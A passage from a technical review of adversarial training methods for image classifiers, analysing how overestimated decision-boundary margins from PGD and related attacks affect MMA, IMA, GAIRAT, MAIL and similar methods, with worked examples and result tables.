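the input is 0, and the boundary points are −2 and 1. The true margin is 1, but gradient descent from the input returns −2. Suppose that training can change only the slope, 0.5. Raising the score at −2 means lowering the slope. At a slope of 0.4, the score at −2 rises from 0 to 0.2 and the left boundary point moves out to −2.5. To the right of 0.4, however, the logit margin is now 2 − 2.1x, which reaches zero at 0.95. The estimated margin has grown from 2 to 2.5 while the true margin has fallen from 1 to 0.95. Anyone who monitored training with the same search would see a 25% improvement.

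The result also holds when the other weights aren't frozen. The next table shows one gradient step of size 0.05 that adjusts the constant 1, the slope 0.5 and the coefficient 2.5 together.

| Point used for the update | Left boundary point | Right boundary point | True margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | −2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −2, which the search found | −2.63 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1, the nearest | −1.91 | 1.06 | 1.06 |

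In an ordinary network with millions of weights, the weight gradients at two boundary points may point in similar or conflicting directions. They are probably similar if both points lie on the same smooth stretch of boundary, so a search that goes in the wrong direction but ends on the same stretch should do less harm than one that ends on a different part of the boundary.

### The threshold and the stored radius

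MMA training handles each batch of images in four steps:

1. Separate the images that the network classifies correctly from those it gets wrong.
2. For each correct image, run AN-PGD (PGD followed by bisection) from the radius stored for that image.
3. Store the length of the new perturbation. If it is below d_max, add the perturbed image to an adversarial batch.
4. Update the weights on the misclassified images, the correct images and the adversarial batch.

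For CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues used ten PGD steps, each a quarter of the radius long, and ten bisections. They capped the perturbation at 1.05 times d_max.

Step 3 can exclude a vulnerable image from adversarial training. In the ReLU example with d_max = 1.5, the true margin of 1 is below the threshold, but the estimate of 2 is above it, so the image never enters the adversarial batch. With d_max = 2.4, the image would enter at first but drop out after the single slope update described above, even though that update made it more vulnerable. A search that finds no misclassified point also excludes the image, because MMA training treats the failure as a very large margin. Rony and colleagues' training with DDN also has no adversarial example to use in that case, because the attack returns the unperturbed image.

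The published results allow a rough estimate of how often PGD puts an image on the wrong side of the threshold. Ding and colleagues attacked each finished CIFAR-10 network with ten PGD runs of 100 steps. They then tried transfer attacks, which reused the perturbations PGD had found against the other 31 networks in the comparison. If a transferred perturbation succeeds where direct PGD failed, then PGD missed a misclassified point within the radius. The table gives the share of test images still classified correctly at a radius equal to each network's threshold, averaged over two random seeds.

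| Threshold d_max (ℓ∞) | After direct PGD | After direct and transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 12/255 | 24.2% | 23.3% |
| 20/255 | 14.9% | 8.2% |
| 32/255 | 7.0% | 0.9% |

At a threshold of 32/255, about seven in every eight images that survived direct PGD had a true margin below the threshold. These were only about 6% of all test images, but the search during training was much weaker, with one run of ten steps, so it probably missed more. MMA training can correct an overestimated margin later because it searches again for every correctly classified image on each pass through the data.

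The stored radius can correct an overestimate or preserve it. In the earlier two-coordinate example, whose true margin is 0.794, PGD in a ball of radius 2 followed by bisection gave an estimate of 0.831. If the weights stay fixed and the next search uses 0.831 as its radius, PGD run to convergence gives 0.794, because the smaller ball corrects the direction. In the ReLU example, by contrast, a search that starts at the input returns −2 again, whatever the stored radius.

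A large stored radius also makes the search coarser. When AN-PGD finds no boundary crossing, its bisection ends near the maximum length, which is 33.6/255 for a threshold of 32/255. Each PGD step on the next pass is then 8.4/255 long, which is more than the entire distance to the boundary for an image with a true margin of 6/255.

Ding and colleagues also used estimated margins to choose which network to keep. They saved copies during training, measured each copy's average AN-PGD margin on 5,000 held-out images, and kept the copy with the largest average. This rule favours large overestimates as well as large true margins. For example, a copy with a true average of 0.97 and an estimate of 1.10 would be chosen over one with a true average of 1.00 and an estimate of 1.05.

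### A loss surface too flat for PGD

Training on boundary points can make the margin harder to estimate. Ding and colleagues first trained a network with each correctly classified image replaced by its estimated boundary point. They then took images on which PGD had failed at 8/255 and plotted the network's logit margin along the line from each image to its perturbed version. The curves were flatter than those of a network trained with PGD at a fixed radius. They suspected that this flatness weakened PGD during training, which would worsen both the estimates of the nearest boundary point and the training.

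A likely reason is that the loss at a boundary point does not directly train the network to raise the correct class's score at the image itself. To address this, the final version of MMA training adds the loss on unperturbed images, giving it one-third of the weight and the original MMA loss two-thirds. This split worked best of the three tested.

The next table shows robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The MMA figures are averages over two networks with a threshold of 32/255, and the last row is for a single network.

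| Training | Direct PGD | Direct and transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MMA without the clean loss | 54.9% | 46.7% |
| MMA with the clean loss | 49.2% | 46.6% |
| PGD at a fixed radius of 8/255 | 46.5% | 46.5% |

Under direct PGD alone, the first version of MMA training beat fixed-radius training by more than eight percentage points. Transfer attacks removed nearly all of that lead but barely affected the fixed-radius network, so the lead had mostly come from PGD failing on MMA-trained networks. The clean loss made PGD's measurement more accurate but did not make the networks more robust at 8/255. Averaged over eight radii from 4/255 to 32/255, the clean loss raised robust accuracy under the combined attacks by about one point, from 21.3% to 22.3%.

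Ding and colleagues doubted that gradient masking explained the gap. They ran SPSA, an attack that estimates slopes from changes in the network's output instead of computing gradients, on 100 test images, and it never succeeded where PGD had failed. But SPSA also follows the local slope, so it too could fail on a flat surface. The successful transfer attacks are stronger evidence, since they prove that misclassified points existed where PGD had found none.

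At least one other training method shares this problem with MMA training. On MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, transfer attacks lowered robust accuracy by about three points for an MMA-trained network and by eleven points for a network trained with PGD at a radius that grew from 0 to 0.4.

### Evidence that margins grew

Ding and colleagues used the DDN attack to track the margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images during MMA training with a threshold of 3.0 and PGD training with a fixed radius of 2.5, both in ℓ2. Average margins grew under both methods. After training, 20.4% of the images had estimated margins below 0.05 with MMA, compared with 37.8% with PGD. They concluded that PGD training, unlike MMA training, stops increasing the margins of hard images.

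Overestimation doesn't weaken this result much. Estimated margins are never too small, so each share can only be too low. The comparison would reverse only if DDN had failed to find nearby misclassified points for at least another 17% of the images on the MMA-trained network.

The comparison may reflect ordinary accuracy more than margins, though. A misclassified image has a margin of zero. On test images, the MMA-trained network misclassified 17.9% and the PGD-trained network 34.8%. That difference of 16.9 points is almost the same as the 17.4-point difference in the share of images with margins below 0.05. If error rates on the training images were similar to those on the test images, most of the images with such small margins were misclassified. A fixed radius of 2.5 is also very large for CIFAR-10, which makes PGD training look worse than it would at a radius chosen for accuracy.

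Distances from the C&W attack on 1,000 test images allow a fairer comparison. MMA training is designed to increase the average distance, shown below, apart from the cap at d_max.

| Dataset and training (ℓ2) | Accuracy without attack | Average estimated margin |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD at 1.0 | 83.8% | 1.01 |
| CIFAR-10, MMA with threshold 2.0 | 84.2% | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD at 2.5 | 65.2% | 1.19 |
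| CIFAR-10, MMA with threshold 3.0 | 81.2% | 1.09 |
| MNIST, PGD at 2.0 | 98.6% | 2.32 |
| MNIST, MMA with threshold 4.0 | 98.5% | 2.67 |

At similar accuracy, MMA training had an advantage of 2% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on MNIST. On small CIFAR-10 networks with known ℓ∞ margins, C&W's average error was at least 10.7%, so a slightly larger error on the MMA-trained network could explain the whole 2% advantage. The MNIST result is more convincing, especially because transfer attacks made little difference to the MNIST networks trained in ℓ2.

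### The AutoAttack retest

The best-known MMA network for CIFAR-10, with a threshold of 32/255, correctly classified 84.36% of test images without an attack and 47.18% under direct and transfer attacks at 8/255. PGD training at 8/255 scored 85.14% and 46.47%. Ding and colleagues also reported that TRADES, an existing method, did better at 8/255, with 52.92%, but slightly worse than MMA training at 16/255 and above.

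Results for MMA training were less favourable when Xu and colleagues tested it with AutoAttack in 2023. They trained a new network with the same threshold of 32/255, using a wider architecture and a more recent training recipe, and trained the competing methods in the same way.

| ℓ∞ radius | PGD training at 8/255 | MMA training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.65% | 83.22% |
| 2/255 | 79.08% | 74.24% |
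| 4/255 | 71.24% | 64.42% |
| 8/255 | 53.20% | 44.02% |
| 12/255 | 32.94% | 26.45% |
| 16/255 | 16.12% | 13.78% |

MMA training's figure at 8/255 is about three points below the original network's 47.18%, even though the new network is larger. Because the networks differ, this drop doesn't measure the error in the original evaluation. The gap between the two columns is more informative because both networks faced the same attack. MMA training was worse at every radius, including radii well above the 8/255 that PGD training used. So it didn't trade robustness at small radii for robustness at large ones, which had been the argument for adapting the radius to each image.

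The stronger attack only partly explains why the two studies disagree. PGD training did much better in the later study than in the earlier one, and a stronger attack cannot raise a network's robust accuracy. The larger network and newer recipe evidently helped PGD training more than they helped MMA training.

### IMA: a radius that grows after every failure

In *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, Ma and Liang (2020) blamed margin overestimation for MMA training's loss of accuracy on unperturbed images. They called overestimation "inevitable" because a search can hardly find the exact point where the shortest perturbation meets the boundary. Their method, IMA, approaches the boundary from the inside by starting with a small radius for each image and gradually enlarging it.

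On each pass, IMA runs up to 20 PGD steps within the image's current radius, E. If a step crosses the boundary, it stops and bisects between the last two points to get a training point x̃ close to the boundary. If no step crosses, x̃ is the last PGD point. The network trains on both x and x̃, and the radius then changes by one of two rules:

- if the network had classified both x and x̃ correctly, E becomes E + Δ;
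- otherwise, E becomes (‖x̃ − x‖ + E)/2.

IMA also caps E at ε. If Δ = 0.03 and the radius is 0.60, a failed search raises the radius to 0.63. If PGD instead crosses the boundary at 0.50 and the second rule applies, the radius falls to 0.55.

Growing the radius slowly is a reasonable way to improve the estimate. If PGD found a misclassified point whenever the ball contained one, and the weights stayed fixed, the radius at which it first succeeded would be within Δ of the true margin. PGD is also more likely to find the right direction in a ball that only just reaches the boundary.

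The weakness is the first rule, which treats every failed search as evidence of a larger margin. In the ReLU example, PGD from the input moves left at any radius and never searches the right-hand side, so IMA's radius grows past the true margin of 1 until it reaches 2. IMA ends with the same overestimate as MMA training but takes longer to reach it. As the radius grows, the network trains on points to the left of the input, which pushes the left boundary away and brings the right one closer. Unlike MMA training, IMA keeps an image in adversarial training after a failed search.

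As published, the algorithm also enlarges some radii after a successful search. The bisection returns a midpoint without checking its class, and about half of these midpoints should fall on the correct side of the boundary. When one does, the first rule adds Δ to the radius even though PGD has just crossed the boundary. If this happens half the time, the radius settles, on average, about 2Δ above the distance found. This excess is 0.06 in the CIFAR-10 experiments, but it would be 4 in an experiment on lung scans, where Δ was 2 and the maximum radius 12. The training point stays near the boundary, so the larger radius mainly affects the next search.

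Ma and Liang also argued that the radii eventually stop growing. When two classes have equally many perturbed training points on a stretch of boundary, their losses pull it equally in opposite directions, so it stays in place. This argument requires only that the perturbed points lie on the boundary. They could still be far from the boundary points nearest the original examples, so a stable radius is not evidence of an accurate margin.

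### IMA against MMA

On CIFAR-10 with a maximum radius of 3.0 in ℓ2, IMA classified 88.3% of unperturbed test images correctly, compared with 82.1% for MMA training. Under PGD at a radius of 0.5, IMA's accuracy was 65.7% and MMA training's was 64.3%. Ma and Liang took MMA training's lower accuracy on unperturbed images as a sign of overestimated margins, but they did not measure the margins. Their results for other maximum radii suggest a simpler explanation.

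| Maximum radius or threshold | IMA: no attack | IMA: PGD at 0.5 | MMA: no attack | MMA: PGD at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 89.35% | 65.30% | 88.02% | 66.19% |
| 2.0 | 88.21% | 66.28% | 84.22% | 65.98% |
| 3.0 | 88.31% | 65.66% | 82.11% | 64.25% |

With a threshold of 1.0, MMA training nearly matched IMA's best accuracy without attack and was slightly more robust than IMA with a maximum radius of 1.0. Most of MMA's disadvantage at 3.0 therefore came from the higher threshold. Changing the maximum radius hardly affected IMA, partly because of its schedule. IMA ran for 100 passes after ordinary training and could add at most 0.03 to an image's radius per pass, so an image could reach 3.0 only at the end, and only if PGD had failed on every pass. IMA thus trained with perturbations much smaller than its nominal maximum, which would preserve accuracy whether or not its margin estimates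 were better.

Ma and Liang also reported no CIFAR-10 results above a radius of 0.5, so their comparison misses the gains that a higher threshold can bring at larger radii. In the original MMA experiments, raising the threshold from 1.0 to 3.0 lowered robust accuracy under direct PGD from 66.2% to 64.3% at a radius of 0.5, but raised it from 15.6% to 33.5% at 1.5. Ma and Liang tested only with PGD and a shorter attack of the same kind, without the transfer attacks that had exposed PGD's failures on MMA-trained networks. On the lung scans, IMA's lead over MMA training without an attack was 0.25 percentage points, or one image in 400.

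The IMA paper acknowledges that IMA still overestimates margins, and claims that it overestimates them much less than MMA training does. This is plausible for errors caused by too large a search radius, but the paper supports the claim only with a diagram and differences in accuracy. Comparing both methods' estimates with exact margins on a small network would test it far better.

### AMAT: a margin defined by the loss

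*Adaptive Adversarial Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of DNNs for Medical Image* (Ma and Liang, 2022) extended the idea to tasks such as outlining an organ in a scan, locating landmarks on an X-ray and detecting blood cells. These tasks don't assign one class to a whole image, so they have no decision boundary of the kind described so far. The paper's method, AMAT, defines an image's margin as the largest perturbation that training can use without harming performance on unperturbed images.

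AMAT runs PGD at the image's current radius and compares the resulting loss with a threshold ξ. If the loss is below ξ, the radius grows by Δ. Otherwise, the radius becomes the average of its old value and the length of the perturbation, as in IMA. To choose ξ, Ma and Liang trained a network normally and recorded its losses on the training images. For outlining organs, they set ξ to the mean of these losses, and for the other tasks they added two standard deviations to the mean. When a task had several loss terms, the radius grew only if every term was below its own threshold.

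A weak search again looks the same as a large margin. If PGD fails to raise the loss, perhaps because the gradients are uninformative, the radius grows even if a much more harmful perturbation exists nearby. AMAT also has less protection than IMA against a radius that has grown too large. It doesn't bisect. It averages the radius with the perturbation's length, but PGD usually ends at or near the edge of its ball, so the two are about equal and the radius barely changes. The published algorithm also has no maximum radius, so errors can accumulate over training.

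Ma and Liang compared AMAT only with fixed-radius adversarial training and reported better robustness with less loss of accuracy on unperturbed images. These results support adapting the perturbation to each image, but they cannot show whether the radii are accurate because the experiments included neither exact margins nor another adaptive method.

### Margin error or the objective?

Imperfect search alone is unlikely to explain why MMA training fell nine points behind PGD training at 8/255, because PGD training also relies on an imperfect search with the same number of steps. PGD training gives every image a perturbation of up to 8/255, while MMA training gives the smallest perturbations to the images closest to the boundary. It would do so even if every margin were exact. An image with a true margin of 2/255 would then get a perturbation of 2/255, so training would do little at that point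 to make the network withstand a larger one.

But training near the boundary can work well. Xu and colleagues' method, DyART, also trains on estimated boundary points, but it includes the denominator that MMA training leaves out. In experiments with a different type of normalisation layer, robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 38.6% for MMA training, 46.3% for PGD training and 50.0% for DyART. DyART normally gives more weight to images with smaller margins. When Xu and colleagues instead weighted all margins below the threshold equally, as in the MMA objective, robust accuracy was still 49.7%.

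This result suggests that MMA training's trouble lies more in how it maximises the capped average margin than in the goal itself. Margin error is one of several possible causes. DyART used 20 steps of a modified FAB attack and discarded boundary points that failed a rough test of being locally nearest, whereas MMA training accepts whatever boundary point AN-PGD returns. But DyART also weighted the gradients correctly and used a threshold of 16/255 instead of 32/255. Adding DyART's search to MMA training, with MMA's loss and threshold unchanged, would show how much of the eleven-point gap between the two methods comes from the search.

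## Training that ranks or weights examples by estimated margin

Some training methods keep one perturbation radius for the whole dataset and use estimated margins to decide how much each example counts. They minimise a weighted sum of the losses on attacked examples,

Σ wᵢ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), with Σ wᵢ = 1,

and give the largest weights to examples near the decision boundary. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, proposed one such method, GAIRAT. They argue that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every attacked example, so training should concentrate on those whose labels an attack can easily change.

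Weighting works with less accurate estimates than MMA training does, because it uses only the order of the margins, not their sizes. Suppose each weight is inversely proportional to the estimated margin, and inputs A and B have true margins of 1 and 1.5.

| Estimates for A and B | Weight of A | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.5 (exact) | 60% | 40% |
| 2 and 3 (both doubled) | 60% | 40% |
| 2 and 1.6 | 44% | 56% |

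Doubling both estimates does not change the weights. In the last row, A's estimate is twice its true margin while B's is only 7% too high, so A gets the smaller weight even though it is the more vulnerable input.

B's true margin is 1.5 times A's, so the order reverses when A's ratio of estimated to true margin is more than 1.5 times B's. Inputs with similar margins therefore swap places easily, but these swaps hardly matter. Only a large error, such as a search that fails altogether, would swap a very vulnerable input with a safe one.

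A thorough attack would probably rank the examples well enough, given the R² of about 0.99 on small networks. But it is too slow for training, so most weighting methods use a proxy for distance that is faster to compute.

### Counting PGD steps

GAIRAT counts the PGD steps needed to change an example's label. If the count is κ and PGD runs for K steps, the weight before normalisation is

w = ½ [1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))],

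where λ is a setting, equal to 0 in the main CIFAR-10 experiment. With K = 10, an example that the network already misclassifies has a weight of almost 1. The weight is 0.88 at four steps, 0.12 at six and 0.00005 at ten. Examples that survive the attack thus have about one twenty-thousandth of the influence of misclassified ones. GAIRAT applies these weights only after an initial period of ordinary adversarial training.

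Zhang, Zhu and colleagues approximate distance by multiplying the step size by κ, the number of PGD steps needed to misclassify an example. In their main experiment the step size was 0.007 and the radius 0.031, so PGD could reach the edge of its ball on the fifth step. Later steps can change the direction of the perturbation but not lengthen it. If PGD first succeeds on the seventh step, the estimated distance is 0.049, although the misclassified point is at most 0.031 from the original example.

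When PGD fails, the count of ten corresponds to a distance of 0.07, which may be far too small. This is harmless for a safe example, which still ranks among the safest, but PGD's failure on a vulnerable example does harm because it gives that example the same high rank.

*Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports a case in which PGD's step count overestimated an example's margin. PGD stalled after about 14 steps and still had not changed the label at its limit of 50, but a version with momentum and a line search changed it on step 15. GAIRAT's formula with K = 50 gives a weight of 0.98 for a count of 15 and 0.00005 for a count of 50.

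### Margins measured at the output

Wang and colleagues replaced the step count with a probabilistic margin, the network's probability for the correct class minus its highest probability for any other class:

PM = p_y − max over k ≠ y of p_k.

MAIL sets each example's weight to 1/(1 + e^(γ(PM − β))), where PM is its probabilistic margin, and then normalises the weights. A probabilistic margin lies between −1 and 1 and is not a distance, so it cannot overestimate or underestimate one and can err only by putting examples in the wrong order.

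MAIL can compute PM on the original image or on the attacked one. Wang and colleagues preferred the attacked image because it gave slightly better results in their tests. They describe PM as independent of the path an attack takes, but PM on the attacked image still depends on where PGD ends. If PGD misses a nearby misclassified point, PM stays high and the example looks safe.

The settings γ and β matter as much as the measure. When MAIL builds on ordinary adversarial training, γ is 10 and β is −0.5. An attacked image exactly on the boundary gets a weight of 0.007, compared with 0.99 for one that the network misclassifies with full confidence. Most of the weight therefore goes to images that PGD has pushed far past the boundary. When MAIL builds on TRADES, which penalises differences between a network's predictions on original and attacked images, γ is 2 and β is 0, so the largest weight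 is only about seven times the smallest.

The logit margin is also in use for choosing which examples to attack at all. In December 2025, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, ran PGD on only a quarter of each batch. They drew the examples at random with probabilities proportional to

1 / (|m(x)| + c),

where m(x) is the logit margin and c is a small constant. Like the probabilistic margin, the logit margin can only misorder. Because of the absolute value, the formula also treats a confident mistake like a confident correct answer, and so rarely selects either.

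On CIFAR-10, the network trained by using logit margin to choose which images to perturb classified 40.25% of images correctly under a 40-step PGD attack, compared with 38.02% when PGD perturbed every training image and 30.23% when it perturbed a random quarter. Training took 22% less time than full PGD training. The paper gives no AutoAttack results, and its full-PGD baseline seems weak, since Wang and colleagues measured 48.91% under PGD for ordinary adversarial training with the same type of network, ResNet-18.

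### Grades and budgets

Moderate-margin training (Liang, Qian and colleagues, *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, 2022) ranks examples to choose their perturbation radii. It measures ℓ∞ distances with DeepFool and sorts the correctly classified examples into the nearest 40%, the next 30% and the farthest 30%. The radius is the largest distance within the nearest group, the average within the middle group and the smallest within the farthest group. Misclassified examples get no perturbation.

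If DeepFool overestimated every distance by the same factor, the three groups would stay the same, but every radius would be too large by that factor. The size of the error therefore matters here as well as the order of the examples.

To save time, Liang and colleagues replaced the DeepFool distances in their experiments with the network's largest class score. Images scoring up to 2 got a radius of 5/255, those from 2 to 6 got 10/255, and those above 6 got 15/255. This score can rank images badly because it ignores the other classes. An image whose top two scores are 7.0 and 6.9 gets the largest radius, although the network barely separates the two classes. Adding 5 to every score would move many images into a higher group without changing any prediction or margin.

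The method still did slightly better than standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.49%, compared with 47.67%, and its accuracy without an attack was 85.32%, compared with 83.50%. It also used a different loss and a second network as a teacher, so the grading may account for only part of the gain.

Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, set the radius of each example with a smooth formula:

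εᵢ = ε · e^(α·PM),

where PM is the probabilistic margin of the original image. On CIFAR-10, ε is 8/255 and α is 0.58, so radii range from about 4.5/255 for a confident mistake to 14.3/255 for a confident correct answer. An image on the boundary gets 8/255, whereas MMA training would give it almost no perturbation. PM can again only misorder, and the formula limits the damage, since the largest radius is just over three times the smallest and every example stays in adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy was 54.16%, compared with 51.92% for a fixed radius.

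### PGD results and AutoAttack results

GAIRAT's published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57.81% under 20-step PGD, compared with 51.96% for ordinary adversarial training. Wang and colleagues later trained networks of the same architecture and tested them with 100-step PGD and AutoAttack.

| Training | PGD | AutoAttack | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 49.43% | 48.46% | 1.0 |
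| TRADES | 54.88% | 53.40% | 1.5 |
| GAIRAT | 58.74% | 40.30% | 18.4 |
| MAIL with ordinary adversarial training | 58.86% | 47.10% | 11.8 |
| MAIL with TRADES | 57.40% | 53.90% | 3.5 |

GAIRAT led ordinary adversarial training by nine points under PGD but trailed it by eight under AutoAttack. MAIL's lead over ordinary adversarial training also disappeared under AutoAttack, and its lead over TRADES shrank to half a point. Fakorede and colleagues found the same pattern with a slightly larger network. GAIRAT's accuracy fell from 60.76% under PGD to 42.29% under AutoAttack, and MAIL's fell from 60.49% to 47.11%, while that of ordinary adversarial training fell only from 56.12% to 51.92%.

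Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had noticed part of the problem, reporting that robust accuracy dropped to around 40% under a C&W attack. They blamed a mismatch between the attacks used in training and testing. In another experiment they added 500,000 extra images and gave each example two adversarial versions, one from PGD with weight w and one from C&W with weight 1 − w, so that no example could lose its influence entirely. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 59.64%, compared with 59.53% for the same kind of training without the weights. The weighting no longer caused a large loss, but it also gave no real benefit.

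### Wrong order or hidden weakness?

Misordering could explain GAIRAT's poor AutoAttack result, since a failed PGD run gives a vulnerable example almost no weight in training. Wang and colleagues' experiments give this explanation some support. On ResNet-18, replacing step counts with probabilistic margins raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 36.3% to 44.1%, though it barely changed the PGD result. But the replacement also changed the formula for the weights, so better ordering may not explain the whole gain. Even with the new measure, MAIL did no better than ordinary adversarial training, which scored 44.9%.

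In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) showed that much of GAIRAT's apparent advantage came from PGD failing in the evaluation. They multiplied the network's scores by ten before computing the attack's loss, which changes no prediction but lowered GAIRAT's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 53.76% to 43.89%. The same change weakened the attack on an ordinary adversarially trained network, whose accuracy rose from 46.73% to 52.61%. They attributed GAIRAT's result to gradient masking caused by the weighting.

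Small score differences probably explain why scaling helped. Suppose the correct class scores 1.0, the closest rival 0.9 and the other eight classes 0. The rival then has only 24% of the probability assigned to wrong classes, so the cross-entropy gradient mostly reflects the eight classes that score far below the correct one. Multiplying the scores by ten raises the rival's share to 99.9%, so PGD moves the example towards the rival class.

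GAIRAT networks have small logit margins. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, plotted these margins for attacked training images. Ordinary adversarial training produced two peaks, one near zero for difficult images and one at much larger margins for easy images. GAIRAT and MAIL produced a single sharp peak near zero, because the weighting had shrunk the margins of easy images without increasing those of difficult ones.

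Their mathematical analysis suggests why extra weight has so little effect. In a simplified model where training adjusts an example's scores directly, the logit margin under cross-entropy eventually grows like the logarithm of weight times training time. Doubling an example's weight therefore adds only about 0.7 to its logit margin, however long training lasts. Reducing a weight by a factor of 20,000, as GAIRAT can, lowers the logit margin far more than doubling a weight raises it.

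Kanai and colleagues tested an alternative that still ranks examples by logit margin. For the 40% of each batch with the smallest logit margins under attack, they replaced cross-entropy with a loss that penalises small margins more strongly, and they kept the ordinary loss for the rest. A ResNet-18 trained this way reached 49.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 48.0% for ordinary adversarial training, 39.6% for MAIL and 37.7% for GAIRAT. The ranking also depended on PGD and was presumably imperfect, but it did not reduce robustness.

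These experiments suggest that the weighting does more harm than errors in the order. Steep weights leave easy examples poorly protected, and the resulting small logit margins keep PGD from detecting the damage. Misordering probably makes the problem worse, especially when step counts are used to estimate the margin. Even a more careful distance estimate may add little, since DyART did almost as well with equal weights.

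### How well the logit margin orders examples

*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) gives further evidence against misordering as the main cause. The paper calls a network margin-consistent if its logit margins rank inputs in the same order as their true margins. It proves that this holds exactly when, for every radius, some cut-off on the logit margin separates the inputs with true margins up to that radius from the rest.

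They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.75 means 87.5% of pairs are in the same order. The percentages in the table are calculated from the reported values of τ.

| Networks | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 17 CIFAR-10 networks, ℓ∞ | 0.68 to 0.82 | 84% to 91% |
| 13 CIFAR-100 networks, ℓ∞ | 0.74 to 0.85 | 87% to 93% |
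| 5 ImageNet networks, ℓ∞ | 0.63 to 0.78 | 82% to 89% |
| DyART on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.43 | 72% |
| MMA training on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.28 | 64% |

For most of these networks, the logit margin would be a reasonable basis for weighting. It can be computed in a single forward pass, and most of the pairs of examples it ranks in the wrong order probably have similar true margins.

However, Ngnawé and colleagues estimated the true margins with the FAB attack, so the reference distances also contain errors. They checked these distances by comparing the share of images with FAB distances above 8/255 to robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the same radius. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. This check covers only one radius, and AutoAttack includes a version of FAB, so both could miss the same nearby adversarial examples. FAB's errors make τ too low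 if they are unrelated to the logit margin, but they could make it too high if FAB tends to overestimate distances for images with large logit margins.

The two exceptions are networks whose training tried to enlarge estimated margins directly. For MMA training, the low τ could come from the logit margins, poor FAB distances on a network that had already proved hard for PGD, or both. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small extra network on 5,000 training images to predict FAB distances from each classifier's internal features. This raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 for MMA training and from 0.43 to 0.62 for DyART. The features therefore contained information about the FAB distances that the logit margin missed, but better predictions do not show that those distances were correct.

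None of the networks was trained with GAIRAT or MAIL. High values of τ on other networks show that, before any weighting begins, the logit margin can rank examples well, but training with steep weights changes the logit margins and may change how well they rank the examples.

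## Training at a fixed radius with an imperfect search

Standard adversarial training depends on a search, though it never computes a margin. For each image, PGD looks for the point with the highest loss within a fixed radius ε, and the network trains on the point it returns. *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes this as an easier problem than finding the margin. Many overestimates are harmless in this setting. If an image has a true margin of 2/255 and ε is 8/255, PGD may cross the boundary at 5/255 instead, and the network still trains on a misclassified point.

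If the ball contains a misclassified point and PGD misses it, training treats the image as safe and does little to correct the error. Suppose PGD returns a point where the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95, while at another point in the ball that probability is only 0.20. The training loss is then 0.05, although the worst loss in the ball is at least 1.61. The update is also much weaker. When the correct class has probability p, the cross-entropy gradient with respect to its score has size 1 − p, which is 0.05 at the point PGD returned and 0.80 at the point it missed.

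### What an exact search would guarantee

Ding and colleagues proved what fixed-radius training does to the margin if the search is exact. Let μ be the lowest logit margin anywhere in the ball before an update, and let r be the distance from the image to the nearest point where the logit margin is μ or less. Suppose the update raises the lowest logit margin in the ball. No point in the ball is then as low as μ, so r, which was at most ε, must now be greater than ε. The update has therefore increased r, but how r relates to the true margin d depends on the radius:

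- If ε < d, the network classifies the whole ball correctly, so μ is positive. On the way to the boundary the logit margin passes μ before it reaches zero, so r ≤ d. Training raises a lower bound on the margin.
- If ε = d, then μ = 0 and r is the margin. Training raises the margin itself.
- If ε > d, the ball includes misclassified points, so μ is zero or negative and r ≥ d. Training raises only an upper bound, and the margin may shrink.

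A one-dimensional example shows how the margin can shrink when ε > d. Let the logit margin at distance s from the image be 1 − s, so the true margin is 1, and let ε be 2. The lowest logit margin in the ball is then −1. Suppose an update changes the function to 1 − 1.2s up to s = 1.5 and to a constant −0.8 beyond that. The lowest logit margin in the ball rises from −1 to −0.8, but the boundary moves closer to the image, from a distance of 1 to 0.83.

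Ding and colleagues derive the lower-bound result for the cross-entropy loss only when ε is no larger than the distance to their smoothed boundary. With ten classes, the correct class's logit at a point on that boundary can still exceed the largest other logit by up to ln 9, or about 2.2.

### What changes when the search is inexact

The theorem assumes that the true lowest logit margin in the ball rises. Training with PGD is meant to raise the logit margin only at the point PGD found, and a rise there doesn't ensure a rise elsewhere in the ball. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't apply, even when the radius is smaller than the margin.

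The one-unit ReLU example from earlier shows this. Its logit margin is g(x) = 1 + 0.5x − 2.5 · max(0, x − 0.4), the input is 0 and the true margin is 1. With ε = 0.9, PGD starting at the input moves left and returns −0.9, where g is 0.55, but the lowest value in the ball is 0.20, at 0.9. If training lowers the coefficient 0.5 to 0.4, g rises to 0.64 at the point PGD found but falls to 0.11 at 0.9. The true margin shrinks to 0.95, and the lower bound r falls from 0.90 to 0.86.

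A failed search can also make a margin below ε appear to be above it. With ε = 1.5, g is −1 at one end of the ball, and the margin is well below ε. PGD returns the other end, −1.5, where g is 0.25 and the prediction is still correct. The margin therefore appears to exceed ε, and training appears to be raising a lower bound on it.

### Large radii and gradual growth

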